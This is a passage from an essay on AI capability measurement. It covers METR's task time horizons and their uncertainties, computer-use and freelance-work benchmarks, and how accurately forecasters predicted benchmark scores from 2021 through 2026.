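This agent has a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. Such a gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. The 80% horizon is more useful to someone who needs dependable work.

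### From 50 minutes to a working week

METR published its first estimates in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The original version of the paper put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The revised version puts the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, and starts from GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds.

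METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from it. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR researcher Cotra (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours |
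| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

Growth has sped up. On the enlarged task set, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The choice of tasks affects these figures, though. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the old set and 214 minutes on the new one.

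The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the benchmark was nearly saturated. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and few were left. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

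METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is well beyond what the old tasks could measure. But METR adds in the update's full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and the estimates for the longest tasks deserve the least trust.

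### How firm the numbers are

The human times are less reliable than a neat curve makes them look. In the January set, 31 tasks were rated at eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and the rest were estimates. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 attempts at tasks longer than a minute succeeded, and METR calculates a task's length from the successful attempts alone. If someone works for ten hours and gives up, the task is probably longer than those attempts suggest.

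ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how much errors in the human task times affect the results. Taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, because an error that changes all the human times by the same factor also changes every model's horizon by the same factor, so the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be biased, however, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look too short, and recent progress would have been faster than it appears.

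A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI, instead of assuming, as METR does, that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid rise between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from crossing the 2-to-30-minute range.

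METR measured task length by how long the work took professionals who were new to each project. When it tried real repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. Work that takes a newcomer eight hours could therefore take a maintainer 27 to 96 minutes. METR accepts this and advises people to read a two-hour horizon as two hours of a new hire's time.

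The harness matters less here than in the ARC-AGI-3 games. METR ran five models on the same tasks with its old and new test software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, while the other three models showed no statistically significant difference. On the enlarged task set, o3's two results were almost the same, at 116 and 119 minutes. METR first chooses a suitable harness for each model using separate practice tasks, so these comparisons don't show how much a poor harness would lower a model's results.

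### Working from screenshots

A command line suits a language model because everything on it is text, while most office software requires the user to look at a screen and click. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended its earlier method to domains including computer use and self-driving, and found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons.

*OSWorld* (2024) tests computer use with 369 tasks in real applications on a real operating system, such as entering recent transactions from a folder into a bookkeeping spreadsheet. The agent receives a screenshot, a text description of the screen, or both, and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. A script then checks the final state of the computer, for example whether the right figures are in the right cells, so the agent can complete the task in any way that produces the right result.

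People completed 72.4% of the tasks in OSWorld. The best early agent, GPT-4 working from a text description of the screen, completed 12.2%. The version of GPT-4 that reads images completed about 5% from screenshots alone. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. The corrections make the comparison with the human figure approximate, but they can't account for such a large improvement.

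OSWorld tasks are short, typically taking a person about two minutes. Early agents struggled mostly with finding the right button and noticing when a click had done nothing. OSWorld is therefore good evidence that models can now see and act on a screen, but much weaker evidence that they can organise a day's work there.

### Work that a program can't mark

The most serious objection to METR's tasks is that they are tidier than real work. Each is self-contained and has a clear definition of success and a program to check the result. Real work often has none of these features, and it may also involve other people or a situation that changes during the work.

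METR tested part of this objection by rating its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that progress has not stalled on messy work, but the evidence is limited because even METR's messier tasks were scored automatically. In later work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when a person judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

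*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architectural drawings, animated videos and small games. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at that time passed on 2.5% of the projects.

Even a freelance brief is better defined than many jobs, because someone has already decided what to make. In its November update, METR left more of that decision to the models by asking them to design new tests of AI systems, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, and that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below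 the bar" a year earlier. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the work of staff at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The largest claimed gap comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google released about agents' work inside the two companies. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Another of Naam's comparisons implies that the internal horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

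These ratios are probably too harsh on METR. Naam converted the horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, instead of using horizons that METR had measured. Employees may also give an agent tasks that nobody could complete, a criticism that Naam lists and answers. But even a ratio several times smaller would be a big gap, and it would fit what OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced in September: a system that could do research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, provided they were "well-defined" and under human direction.

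In November, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on easier, verifiable ones, according to Newsroom America. Commenting on METR's update, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding will take much more work.

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so there is good reason to expect a gap between performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. The evidence for this gap is strong, but it is harder to say whether it is growing. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, and concludes that the gap is widening. But ratings for evaluation design improved within a year, which shows that models are getting better at open-ended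 work too. Nobody has a common scale for hours of programming and the quality of a research idea, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### What finishing a long task shows about planning

METR's typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. The agent has to plan, in the sense used here, by remembering what it has tried, choosing its next action based on that, and revising the plan as it goes. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

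Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts by GPT-4 and o1 to see where each went wrong:

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because o1 solved more of the tasks and so its failures come from harder ones. Still, the clearest change is that o1 largely stopped repeating its mistakes. It got better at recovering from a bad step, but this doesn't show that its first plan was any better.

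A longer time horizon could also come from knowledge rather than better planning. METR says agents take fewer actions than people partly because they look up fewer things and often write a program in one go. If a person needs two hours for a task and spends 90 minutes reading the manual for an unfamiliar library, a model that already knows the library has only half an hour's worth of decisions to make. The task still counts as two hours long because its length is based on human time, but the model may have had much less to plan.

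Reliability is another possible explanation. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the idea that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. The same arithmetic applies to a long list of Hanoi moves. Halving that chance would double the horizon without any improvement in planning. If the chance is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's original ratio of a quarter to a sixth doesn't fit this, but METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports METR's figures from that month for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, which is quite close to the predicted ratio.

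Random slips can't be the main explanation for GPT-5's failures. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If it had an independent 50% chance on each attempt, it would succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of tasks. Some tasks of that length were within its ability and others weren't, and the time they take humans doesn't distinguish them.

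An agent can also succeed much more often by retrying, if it can tell when it has succeeded. With a 30% chance per attempt and a reliable test, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of success. Programmers routinely write such tests, and an agent can run them as often as its budget allows. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled without clear feedback, as we would expect if retrying accounts for much of their success. It can't account for all of it, though, because more attempts would have helped little on the third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

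An agent working on software can also usually undo a bad change by restoring the earlier version, whereas a Sokoban player can't take back a wrong push. A time horizon of a working week is strong evidence that an agent can keep making progress on a complicated job and fix its own errors, but much weaker evidence about jobs where it has to foresee errors because it can't undo them.

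## Numerical forecasts of benchmark scores and the results

The laboratory leaders' forecast that reasoning and planning would come next gave no scores and few dates, so people can still argue about how good it was. A forecast that the best model will solve 13% of a set of problems by 30 June 2022 is much easier to judge. Many forecasters also give a range, such as a 90% interval, which should contain the result nine times out of ten. If results often fall outside these ranges, the forecasters were too confident.

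### A maths score three years early

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any model would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU is the general-knowledge exam that OpenAI later used for o1. The other two benchmarks test computer vision. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the results for the first deadline:

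| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Slightly too low |
| Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too high |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Within ten months, models had made nearly all the progress on MATH that the forecasters expected to take four years.

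The size of the error was partly due to luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, according to Steinhardt's follow-up (2023), so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecast for the following year was only 21%, though, so it would still have been much too low.

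The forecasters had some excuses. The prize money came to about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could give. But Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought that 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026 without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that models would do better in 2026 than they already did in 2022.

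*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the contest as evidence that AI experts underestimated progress too. They probably did, but the evidence is weak because hardly any of them had recorded a forecast. Steinhardt relied on his own expectations and his impression of his colleagues'.

He did record forecasts in July 2022, for June 2023. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were close to what he expected. Hypermind's July 2022 forecast of 72.5% for MMLU was again too low, as GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

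### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament between June and October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in AI or other fields and some of them superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The institute's review of those answers, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

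| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters were both too pessimistic about all four outcomes, though the experts gave them two to four times as much probability. One outcome with a forecast probability of 21% is only weak evidence of poor forecasting. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, although they are not independent, since faster progress in language models would have raised all four results.

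Steinhardt gives more detail on the tournament's MATH question, which was about scores in 2024. The experts' median forecast was 80%. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile was only 55%, barely above what Minerva had already achieved. Steinhardt thinks they had missed the Minerva result, which came out close to the deadline.

The experts' advantage was specific to AI. On short-term questions across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

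### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the beginning of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. For each of several benchmarks, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) asked for the best score by 31 December. Most respondents came from the site's newsletter and its followers on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the results:

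| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
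| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |

These forecasts were much better than those from 2021. Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, which contained the result between 70% and 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark, roughly matching the intended 80%. Respondents forecast revenue less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

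The respondents had two advantages over the contestants of 2021. They had chosen to answer a survey about fast AI progress, so they were unlikely to be sceptics, and many of them had seen o3. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard made their forecasts after OpenAI announced that model.

Between 8 and 12 people on the forecasting site Metaculus answered three of the questions that AI Digest's respondents answered. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows forecasts of 70.8% for OSWorld, 70.3% for Cybench and 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified. The first two were closer to the actual scores than the forecasts from AI Digest's respondents, and the third was slightly further off.

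### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year, but the best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace.

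Scores normally rise more slowly as they approach 100%, but this explains only part of the SWE-bench result. A fairer comparison uses the odds of solving a task (the share solved divided by the share not solved). During 2025 these odds rose about eightfold on both Cybench and OSWorld. The same increase would have taken SWE-bench from 71.7% to about 95%, but its odds rose only 1.7-fold. Faulty questions don't explain the gap. Epoch AI, which finds the shortfall puzzling, estimates that 5–10% of the questions are faulty and notes that 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one model.

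Individuals made bolder mistakes. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes one that gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize, during 2025. None did, and a different company's model solved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, the following November.

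### What 2026 has settled so far

That proof also bears on a forecast from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. AI did so about 14 months after the survey closed.

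Nobody can call a 60% forecast wrong because the event occurred. The timing is more telling. If the chance were the same in every year, a 60% probability by the end of 2040 would put only about 7% on the first 14 months:

$$1-0.4^{\,1.2/15.3}\approx 0.07$$

Experts who expected AI to keep improving would presumably have assigned even less probability to the early months. The error is therefore in the same direction as in 2022, though a single event isn't enough to measure its size.

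In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, experts and superforecasters both expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier, though they still disagreed a great deal. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the panel's median forecasts for a set of hard programming-contest problems were low, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected models to solve at least 60% of them by 2030.

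In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted ten things that AI might do by the end of the year, giving five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is Cotra's own marking of them on 13 August:

| Area | About 80% likely | About 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest olympiad problem: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguable |
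| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a practised top player at *Slay the Spire 2*: not yet |
| Making games | A simple two-hour story game: probably done | A first-rate text game: not yet |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film: close | A festival-quality film: not yet |
| Organising | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding for 100 guests: far off |

Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30–50% sooner than expected, though the count alone doesn't show this. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect five of the ten to come true by December (four from the first column and one from the second), and between two and four had done so by mid-August. Mathematics was clearly ahead. Several AI systems had scored full marks at the July olympiad, and the only real doubt about the journal paper was whether a model could write up its results well enough.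 OpenAI's October release settled the mathematical part but not the question about writing.

The organising tasks are the closest to everyday planning, and they went worst. Organising a wedding involves months of dealing with caterers and guests who change their minds, and Cotra blames the agents' reliability and judgment. But nobody has set this task up as a test, so people may also know less about how well agents can do it.

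Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that, as in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were among those who underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

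### Why the forecasts missed

The best-supported explanation for the large errors is that methods changed. A reader pointed out under Steinhardt's post that when the 2021 contestants forecast MATH scores, the published results came from models that answered without a chain of thought and without taking a vote among several answers. Extrapolating from those results gave little indication of what the same kind of model could do when it wrote out its steps.

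In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result among people who responded before the announcement of o3, a reasoning model, and about 10% above it among those who responded afterward. The later respondents had seen the jump that the earlier ones had to predict, so their smaller error does not necessarily mean they were better forecasters.

Forecasters should still consider trends. The 2022 tournament did not show that either individuals or the group median beat a simple program that extended the current trend, although many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. Epoch AI suspects that respondents' Cybench forecasts were too low partly because they did not extend the trend, and partly because they expected companies not to disclose good hacking scores.

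The choice of benchmark may also have contributed to the forecast errors. Designers look for questions that current models get wrong, and a very low first score can make a test seem further out of reach than it is. MATH's creators reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and at least one person told Steinhardt's group that the test was pointless because it was far beyond the models. The evidence is mixed, however, because FrontierMath was also built to be extremely hard, and the median forecast for it was almost exactly right.

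Unclear rules can shift a result by several points or more. The official MATH record in June 2023 was 69.6%. Soon afterwards, GPT-4 reached 84.3% by running code, and forecasters argued about whether that counted. One side pointed out that the human contestants had no calculators, and that a computer can solve some of the problems by trying a thousand numbers. On FrontierMath, the 24% starting score for o3 was OpenAI's own measurement. Epoch AI, whose tests decided the outcome, measured at most 18.7%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks midway through the forecast year.

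A similar problem is that the forecast set no limit on spending for set-up or computation. Cotra thinks an agent might manage the birthday party if someone spent more on these than the job is worth. Problems like these could account for much of the error on OSWorld, but not for a 38-point error on MATH.

A rule also has to specify which people a model must match. The Forecasting Research Institute announced such a match in forecasting itself, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, supports a conclusion similar to the institute's with a live comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems were statistically tied.

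Finally, scores may rise faster than the ability they stand for. This would explain why forecasts of the scores were too low only if forecasters underestimated how hard companies would train for the tests. On SWE-bench, some respondents did anticipate this training, and their forecasts were too high. The more serious risk is predicting a score correctly but misjudging what follows from it. *AI 2027* expected AI to speed up AI research more than it did in 2025, and a randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. Revenue is evidence on the other side, because it was nearly twice what AI Digest's respondents expected, a proportionally larger miss than on any of the five benchmarks.
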